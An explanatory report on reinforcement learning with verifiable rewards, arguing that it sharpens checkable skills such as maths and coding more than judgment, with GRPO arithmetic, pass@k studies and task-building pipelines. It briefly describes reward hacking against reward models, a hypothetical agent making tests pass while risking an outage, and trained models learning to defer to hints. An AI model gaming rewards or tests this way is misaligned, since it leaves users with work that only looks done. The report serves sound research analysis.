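# Why reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards favors narrow skills over judgment

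## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. When the model gets a correct result, training makes it more likely to repeat what led to that result. Since late 2024, the method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. A recurring argument is that it also produces lopsided systems. On this view, RLVR strengthens a model's ability to reach goals that someone else has set and a program can check, but does much less for its ability to foresee the consequences of reaching those goals or judge whether doing so is wise.

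Suppose a user tells an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools such as a file editor and a command line, to make a failing program pass its tests. The agent changes the program to retry a lost connection fifty times instead of three, and the tests pass within seconds. But on a busy day next month, the extra retries may overload a database and bring down a service that thousands of people use. The tests in the training environment don't check for this, so the agent earns the same reward whether or not the change would cause an outage. An engineer who had lived through such an outage might have hesitated or asked somebody, but the reward doesn't favor doing either.

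### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

p(s₁, s₂, s₃, …) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

In pretraining, engineers adjust the network's parameters to make the texts in an enormous collection as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe this as the stage at which a model acquires linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and some ability to reason. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek-V3-Base, a Chinese model, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. A collection that large contains plenty of human judgment,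 from court rulings to accounts of failed projects, so a model already has some judgment before its later training begins. The argument concerns how much the later training adds. In this report, "base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on good answers that people have written, and then use reinforcement learning, which replaces examples with a numerical score called the reward. The model acts, receives a reward, and shifts toward actions that bring more of it. IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future* quotes Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the field, on its ability to handle long series of decisions in which each one changes the situation for the next. The theory can therefore handle rewards that arrive late. But work on language models often uses a simpler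 setup. As Liu and colleagues describe it, many methods of preference training treat each prompt as a separate problem, in which the prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one reward. The calculation leaves out anything the response causes afterwards.

Where the reward comes from is the next difficulty, since most open questions have no correct answer to compare with. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's preferences instead. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, choosing the scores so that they account for the picks:

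probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the comparisons can establish that A beats B but not that either is good. The language model then trains to raise its score, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started, because a model that drifts far tends to find answers that score well through flaws in the reward model. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designers wanted it to measure.

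### The turn to verifiable rewards

RLVR keeps most of this setup but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or fixed procedure that checks the result. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, gives two small examples. In the first, the model has to add up all primes below 20, and it earns a reward of 1 if the number in its answer box is 77. In the second, it has to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and it earns 1 if the function gives the right values on three test inputs and 0 if it fails on any of them. The sample solution passes, although it calls itself twice at every step and would run for days on an input of 60.

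Methods such as STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", used correct answers as a training signal in 2022 and 2023, before the idea had its current name and on a much smaller scale than later work. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on that year's AIME, a mathematics contest for the strongest American high-school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. In the announcement, OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but gave no details of the reward. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use verifiable rewards successfully.

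The term "verifiable rewards" appeared two months after o1, in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a project to publish a complete recipe for training a model after pretraining. The recipe added a last stage of 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned nothing. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call these "ground truth" rewards. But "verifiable" also covers programming tasks, where a test suite can confirm many different correct programs without a single true answer to compare them with.

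In January 2025, Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method to DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped the stage of training on human-written examples and rewarded only correct final results and a fixed output format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps without being taught to. This result is better evidence about the method than the o1 figures because it follows one model through training, whereas OpenAI compared two different models.

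The industry moved quickly after that. Lambert lists more than two dozen notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described RLVR as the de facto new major stage of training that year. By 2026, improvements were coming increasingly from refinement after pretraining, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international scientific report of that name. The scientists saw the greatest progress in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation.

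### Narrow skill, and three parts of judgment

Narrow skill is the ability to reach a goal that someone else has set, where it is possible to check whether the goal has been reached. "Narrow" refers to the form of the task, not its difficulty. Proving a famous conjecture is a narrow skill in this sense if a proof checker can confirm the proof.

Judgment means choosing well when goals compete or are unclear. It is harder to define, and the most useful research for doing so is on wisdom, a closely related concept. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article, the psychologists and computer scientists Johnson, Karimi and colleagues define wisdom as a set of abilities for dealing with intractable problems, which optimization and other analytic techniques cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves conflicting values that share no common scale, because nobody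 can list the possible outcomes or put probabilities on them, or because the situation lies far outside past experience. Sometimes a best answer exists but would take an impossible amount of computation to find.

The article illustrates this with three people, who happen to represent three parts of judgment. These parts differ in whether and when anything could check them, though the article does not dwell on this.

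Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and works out what might have caused the loss. He is using foresight, which is the prediction of what will happen, especially as a result of one's own action. Foresight can be checked against real outcomes, but only after a delay. If an engineer predicts that a code change will bring down a service by the end of January, we find out at the end of January whether the prediction was right. The horizon is the time or number of steps between an action and the outcome used to grade it. In foresight, the horizon is often far too long to wait for during a training run.

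Willa's children are quarrelling about money, and she persuades them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. The difficulty lies in weighing values, and even a complete record of the next thirty years would not settle whether the money mattered more than the peace. Developers can ask raters which advice they prefer and train a model on the answers, but the reward then measures agreement with those raters.

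Judgment includes knowing when to stop, ask or admit ignorance, as when a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. This is the part of judgment that a trainer can often check immediately. The trainer can include questions that have no answer and see whether the model admits this, or compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Johnson and colleagues observe that tests of machine self-knowledge have concentrated on confidence because it is much easier to measure than the rest. They add that such tests resemble laboratory tasks and miss the richness of everyday problems.

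Restraint in action may be checkable too. *RLVP* (2026) argues that verifiers are better at detecting bad moves than at certifying progress, and that developers have wrongly been using them for the latter. An environment can flag a forbidden command the moment an agent issues it, long before anyone knows whether the task will succeed. But somebody has to specify the forbidden moves in advance, and *RLVP* leaves open the problem of discovering them automatically. A rule against deleting the production database is easy to write, but the fifty retries would probably have broken no rule.

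The claim that judgment cannot be checked is therefore too broad. The weighing of values cannot be checked, but knowing when to stop often can, and foresight can be checked once the outcome is known.

Johnson and colleagues also give a partly different explanation of why machines fall short. Ordinary training scores a model's outputs but not the reasoning behind them, so a model may give a wise-looking answer for the wrong reasons. They also raise the possibility that no amount of training would be enough, because current architectures generate text one token at a time and do not plan explicitly. If that is right, better checks would help less than hoped. Their standard is stricter than the one used here, which depends on whether the system's choices are good, not on how it makes them.

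### The argument in four premises

Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a conference talk, calls the core of the argument "verification asymmetry", meaning that models improve rapidly where correctness is easy to establish and make limited progress where verification is weak or delayed, as in research planning and strategic decisions. Scale AI sells data for training models, so it has a commercial interest in what they still need to be trained on, but others make the same observation. The argument has four premises.

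1. Tasks with an automatic check yield far more usable training signal than tasks without one.
2. Judgment mostly lacks such a check, so it yields little.
3. Gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment only in part.
4. The substitutes for a missing check are weaker than a real one.

It follows that this kind of training raises narrow skill faster than judgment. Judgment may also improve, perhaps by a lot. The argument needs all four premises, because a shortage of signal for judgment would matter little if practicing mathematics were enough to produce good judgment, or if some substitute for the missing check worked just as well.

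The least controversial part of the claim is that checkable tasks improve readily. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a reference book on the method, offers the rule of thumb that the more verifiable a task is, the more one can improve it. Slow checks limit that improvement. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek report that they made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long, and that R1 therefore improved little on its predecessor there. A check that takes a month to arrive would be worse by orders of magnitude. Longer attempts also provide less information per token, because a pass-or-fail verdict on a rollout (one complete attempt at a task) carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that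 the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

Early evidence is mixed on whether gains carry over. In *Tülu 3*, the verifiable stage raised the smallest model's score from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems it had trained for, while the average over all benchmarks moved from 64.4 to 64.8 and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. Lambert and colleagues describe the improvements as targeted. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found more carryover. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with a verifier raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 68.4 to 79.2 and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended prompts graded by another model, from 45.6 to 66.9. That is a large spillover, though models trained with a reward model did far better still on such prompts. These benchmarks measure how good an answer looks to a grader, which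 is at best related to judgment, and none of them measures foresight or the weighing of values.

OpenAI's results for o1-preview, the version it released first, are similarly split. Human raters preferred it to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks. Yet the rate of safe responses to the more difficult harmful prompts rose from 71% to 93%, which OpenAI took as a sign that reasoning ability helps a model apply rules to unfamiliar cases. This is evidence for carry-over, but OpenAI had also taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, so the improvement did not come from training on mathematics and code alone.

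The fourth premise looks the least secure. In its favor, Guo and colleagues found that a reward model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and they confined preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. But during that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. (DeepSeek had built its preference data with Arena-Hard's own prompt format, which may have inflated the second score.) In *Where and What to Reward?*, the best of the reward-model runs matched the verifier runs on mathematics and code without seeing a reference answer. Training with a learned judge can evidently improve a model a good deal over a short period. It is much less clear whether it can do so under heavy optimization, and on questions where the raters themselves have poor foresight. The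 same doubt applies to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another AI model uses to grade an answer.

### Why the difference matters

An imbalance between skill and judgment can make an AI system dangerous even if it doesn't have the wrong goals. Much writing about dangerous AI concerns systems that do, and the best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine that pursues paperclips so single-mindedly that it converts the Earth into them. Johnson and colleagues note that harmful failures can come from incompetence as well as malevolence, and that for now the main danger is that systems people rely on will fail them. The agent with its fifty retries, for example, does what the user asked without seeking power or intending harm, but it cannot see the consequences or has never learned to look for them.

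Incompetent systems usually do limited damage because they are bad at everything, including acting. A system with strong narrow skills and weak judgment lacks that limit. It can change thousands of programs in an afternoon, or find and exploit a weakness in a network, while understanding the consequences no better than a beginner would. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson compares AI to a child genius and remarks that nobody would give the nuclear codes to a toddler, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world.

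Organizations use code review, trial periods and second signatures to guard against mistakes by people who are highly skilled but have poor foresight. The same measures work on AI agents as long as the reviewer has better foresight than the agent and enough time to check its work. Both conditions become harder to meet as agents take on longer tasks and produce more work than anyone can read.

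## How a checkable reward changes a model

A verifier returns a number, which training uses to adjust billions of parameters. The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. Its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it explains part of why this training favors narrow skills over judgment.

### One training step

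Take a single prompt, such as the request to make a failing program pass its tests. The model attempts it several times, say eight. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The verifier runs the tests on each attempt and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

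Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

The trainer adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Most versions also limit how far one update can move a token's probability, and many add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The cycle then repeats with other prompts. Lambert points out that ordinary fine-tuning uses each example once or twice, whereas RLVR may use the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

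GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent found the bug in its third step and then spent twenty steps on a pointless detour, passing the check makes the detour more likely too. GRPO relies on averages over many groups rather than on credit assignment within an attempt, which would mean working out which steps caused the result. Helpful steps turn up more often in passes than in failures, while useless steps turn up about equally in both, so their effects cancel. This works well when attempts take little compute and the check is quick.

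In its R1 report, DeepSeek used GRPO to train two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for correctness and format, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the base model on a small set of readable worked solutions and then ran GRPO on checkable tasks. Next they collected good answers from the resulting model, used them as examples for another round of training, and finished with reinforcement learning that combined verifiable and preference rewards. For a smaller model of 32 billion parameters, direct reinforcement learning worked less well than training it to imitate R1's solutions.

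### Why some groups contribute nothing

If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail, even if one of them came within a line of the solution. The model gets no information about which attempt was better. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the penalty for drifting still applies when the advantages are zero, so the model's parameters may still move a little, but the penalty only pulls the model back toward where it started.

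How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, then all G attempts in a group pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At p = 0.5 and G = 8, a group has one chance in 256 of passing throughout and one in 256 of failing throughout, so 99.2% of groups are mixed. The chance falls quickly as the task gets harder:

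| Chance that one attempt passes | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 90.0% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Easy tasks mirror hard ones, so a task that the model passes 95% of the time wastes as many groups as one it passes 5% of the time. (The same formula governs how often a training run encounters a rare harm, which a later section takes up.)

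Mixed groups also differ in how much they contribute. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with pass-or-fail rewards, the update for a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average direction of its passes and that of its failures. The standard deviation is 0.5 when the group splits evenly, 0.43 when two of eight pass, and 0.33 when one of eight passes.

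When a model with 8 billion parameters attempted each of 215,608 mathematics problems 64 times, 44% of groups of eight attempts would have contributed nothing to training. With groups of 64, 17% would still have contributed nothing, largely because the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never. These figures describe the model at one moment. In a simulated training run, which used a single number to represent the model's ability on each problem, the share of groups contributing nothing rose toward 100% as the problems became easy.

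Trainers therefore look for tasks near the limit of a model's ability. They can filter out problems that are too easy or too hard, discard groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail and sample replacements, and add harder problems as the model improves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared such choices using the same number of attempts for each. Training on problems of medium difficulty gave the best average score over five mathematics benchmarks in all three model settings tested.

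But choosing tasks this way requires checkable answers, because a trainer can only tell that a problem is of medium difficulty by counting how many attempts succeed. There is no agreed way to count successes on a question such as whether to raise the number of retries, so the trainer cannot tell whether the question is too easy, too hard or about right for the model.

### What else the reward strengthens

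The verifier checks one property of an attempt, but attempts also differ in many other ways, such as length, tone, and whether the agent read the surrounding code or asked a question. Training makes each of these traits more or less common depending on how often attempts with that trait pass.

Suppose that four of the eight attempts in the earlier example contain a warning that extra retries could overload the database. The warning is equally useful to the user whichever attempts contain it, but its effect on training depends on how many of those attempts pass. If one of the two passes and three of the six failures contain it, their advantages cancel (1.73 against 3 × 0.58), and warnings become neither more nor less common. If both passes and two of the failures contain it, the advantages sum to +2.31 and warnings become more common. If all four warnings occur in failed attempts, perhaps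 because the agent hesitated to make the change that the tests needed, the sum is −2.31 and warnings become rarer.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule. Give every possible output a score for some trait, and let its weight be the factor by which one training step multiplies its probability. Then

change in the average level of the trait = covariance of weight and trait

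This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. (The full equation has a second term, which is zero for any trait determined by the output alone.) If outputs with the trait tend to gain probability, the trait spreads, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. A trait that no output has cannot spread. The equation describes how the average changes but does not predict where a training run will end up.

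The researchers tested it by training a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Models trained with less reliable hints, or none, were unaffected. This makes sense because the questions had four options, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time carries no information.

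The verifier rewarded only correct answers in all of these runs, but the models still learned to defer to whoever had made the suggestion, because deferring was an easy way to get the right answer. A model already good at arithmetic would have gained less from the hints, so the effect may be smaller in larger models. The mechanism still applies to them, since it follows from how training redistributes probability.

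Association can also strengthen things that developers want. In mathematics, the verifier usually checks the final answer and ignores the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, show why reasoning can improve anyway. Suppose that valid reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a, that flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability b, and that a share c of the attempts reason validly. In a large group with standard deviation σ, the average advantages are then

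valid reasoning: +(1 − c)(a − b) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c(a − b) / σ

As long as valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, training makes valid reasoning more common without anyone checking it. Wen and colleagues use the same logic to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. If long chains of reasoning reach the right answer more often than short ones, training makes long chains more common.

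The reward can stop favoring valid reasoning, however. In a replication of an open training recipe, a model with 32 billion parameters answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The flaws may persist because once all the attempts in a group pass, their advantages are zero and the reward no longer separates valid reasoning from flawed.

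Good judgment should spread in the same way wherever it helps attempts to pass. An agent that predicts how a change will affect the test results will pass more tests, so this foresight is rewarded. Predicting what the change will do to a database next month doesn't affect the test results, so it can spread only if it happens to occur alongside behavior that does.

### New ability or more reliable ability

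RLVR makes some behaviors more common, but researchers disagree about whether it can also produce abilities that the base model lacked. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This measures reliability when k = 1 and, when k is large, roughly what the model can do at all if someone picks out the correct attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.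 During one of the study's training runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A made-up case with two problems shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its pass@1 is 16%. With 128 attempts, it is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@128 is about 96%. If training raises A to 95% but lowers B to 0%, pass@1 triples to nearly 48% and pass@128 drops to 50%.

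On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but adds no new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise performance at every k. They also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that the choice made little difference. In a further analysis of only two problems, the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions.

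Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers, so a base model that makes a thousand attempts may reach the right one through bad reasoning. They therefore counted an attempt only if its answer and reasoning were both correct. Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they had another language model judge each one several times and confirmed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems themselves. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the difference was small, and on Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the training brought no improvement.

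This objection addresses only part of the case. Yue and colleagues anticipated it and read the reasoning themselves for the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, against 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Those samples are small, and one valid solution per problem is a lenient standard. But Yue and colleagues also found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics, though they cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark.

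Several papers from 2026 suggest that both effects occur together. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. Others became unsolvable at the same time, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training went on. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. When the model was updated only on the hardest problems, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

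The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found the familiar pattern, with gains at k = 1 and none at larger k, when a model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions. Applying reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Training on worked solutions can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning, though often at a k larger than 32.

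Part of the disagreement may come from treating a problem as a single unit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes complex solutions possible by improving small steps that the model can already perform. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, which would count as never in most experiments. If practice on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the long one 36% of the time. In practice this is a new ability, even though training only made the existing steps more reliable.

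It is less clear whether a model can also learn to combine steps in ways it has never seen. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions but withheld all combinations of them. They found that reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. When earlier training had included some examples of two calculations chained together, reinforcement learning taught the model to chain three to five. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately.

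Studies that look inside the models also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which outputs a model produces but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and takes them as evidence of something new.

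If the base model never solves a task, a pass-or-fail reward gives RLVR no signal, because every attempt fails. Training therefore has to start from something the model already does successfully now and then, and can build from there. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar view as the current consensus, that training sharpens what the base model can already do and may unlock new behavior near the limit of its competence. A reward that grades partial progress loosens the restriction, since eight failed attempts in a group can then receive different scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that such a reward, if accurate, can teach behavior that the base model almost never shows.

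Yue et al. and Wen et al. both worked with open models of at most 32 billion parameters. Yue et al. left open whether much longer training would make a model surpass its base model, so their result does not establish a limit on what the largest training runs can achieve.

### What each answer implies for judgment

None of these experiments measured judgment, so what follows is inference. A base model has already picked up judgment from human text, so it will sometimes produce the attempt in which the agent stops to ask what the database can handle. RLVR only needs to make that response more common, or at least not make it rarer.

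If RLVR mostly sharpens what a model can already do, the main danger is that the model will lose judgment it had before. The falling pass@256 scores show that training can eliminate uncommon solutions even when they are correct and would earn the full reward. Questions that the model rarely asks the user earn nothing, so they are even easier to lose. But sharpening would also make skill depend on the base model. Developers would then have to improve pretraining to get much further, which should improve judgment too. Judgment that had become rare might also be fairly easy to recover with other kinds of training, because the model would not have to learn it from scratch.

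If RLVR adds ability, skill can grow well beyond anything in the human text, while judgment stays near its pretrained level except where it helps attempts pass. The gap between skill and judgment could then be much larger. A good check for any part of judgment would also be more valuable, because training against it could make a model better at that part than the people whose writing it learned from.

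*Primitives and Paths* reports a finding from Qin and colleagues that is less encouraging under either answer. They divided mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification, and found that reinforcement learning mainly made execution more reliable on problems the models already knew how to approach. Weak planning still limited the models on unfamiliar problems. Planning in mathematics is far from judgment, but it is closer to judgment than execution is, and it improved less even though every answer could be checked.

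## Why coding, exploit writing and some design work are easy to practise

A model trained with GRPO learns only from tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so developers need tasks that a model can attempt many times and a program can grade. They have tens of thousands of such tasks for programming but almost none for handling a family quarrel about money. Three accounts written between July 2025 and June 2026 offer explanations for the difference.

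### What a trainer needs from a task

Some tasks take much more effort to do than to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can quickly propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for them takes years.

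Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifiability here has five parts:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A trainer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
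5. The check can rank solutions to a problem from better to worse.

"Proportional" is a figure of speech, since verifiability has no unit. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack the fifth property, because answers are graded only as pass or fail, and suggests averaging the results over many examples. Averaging works for measuring a model, but it helps less in training on a problem that the model always fails, because the average is zero.

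A trainer can also make a task easier to check by preparing it in advance. Anyone can grade a competition problem in seconds with an answer key, or a program with a good set of tests. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, but only once, and the trainer can then use them to check thousands of attempts.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also observes, a benchmark needs a quick and agreed check to become popular, so there are few records of progress, fast or slow, on other kinds of task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced that April, describes the same difficulty. The company judged from daily use that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. But it had difficulty explaining why,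 because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

In *Verifiability* (2025), Karpathy asks how far an AI system can "practice" a task, and gives three requirements. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Wei's five properties all describe the check, but Karpathy's first two requirements describe the attempt, which can be slow, expensive or impossible to repeat even when the check is instant. Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

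In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that this second group of requirements matters as much as the check. He calls it grindability, meaning how easily a model can attempt a task many times in parallel from an identical starting point. A grindable task lets the trainer compare a thousand attempts that differ only in what the model did. Patel thinks current models need this because they learn so little from each example during training.

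All three accounts describe which tasks developers could train on, but developers still have to choose among them. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy's later remark that users are "slightly at the mercy" of what the laboratories put into the mix, and cites the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as an example. Chess was equally easy to check for both models, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain the jump. A model may be weak at a task because nobody has trained it on that task yet.

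### Mathematics and code

Formal mathematics is close to ideal for practice. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. A trainer can also run as many copies of the checker as the hardware allows.

The results of 2026 are what verifier's law would predict. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that in October OpenAI released an AI proof, with a Lean version, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how well computers can approximate hard problems. His *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reports that in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, both with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

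A model would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward on such a problem until it first succeeded, so the ability presumably came from practice on easier problems and from long searches during the attempt. The proofs are strong evidence that skill carries over from easy checkable problems to very hard ones. They are weaker evidence about tasks with no checker, and people had already decided that these theorems were worth proving.

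Code needs more preparation, but developers have automated most of it. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by Kourabi and industry analyst Dylan Patel (2026), describes how the SWE-rebench benchmark turns the public history of software projects into tasks. It starts with about 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to 30,000 projects. A filter keeps changes that fixed a described problem and added or altered tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the human fix. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

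Another method, SWE-smith, adds to the tasks drawn from history by planting new bugs in working programs and keeping those that break at least one test. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each attempt runs in a container, a sealed copy of the program and everything it needs, so every attempt starts from the same state. Kourabi and Patel report that some laboratories can run more than 10,000 containers at once. With eight attempts per task, that is enough for 1,250 tasks at a time.

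An experiment in Anthropic's system card shows that a good check can help a model with much of a research problem, though it seems to help less with judgment. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem whose solution was unpublished. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find the same four. They also found that the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. They concluded that these faults, together with a time limit, kept it from finding the fifth insight. They cautioned that the task may have been unusually easy to automate because it was well defined and gave clear feedback quickly.

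### Exploit writing

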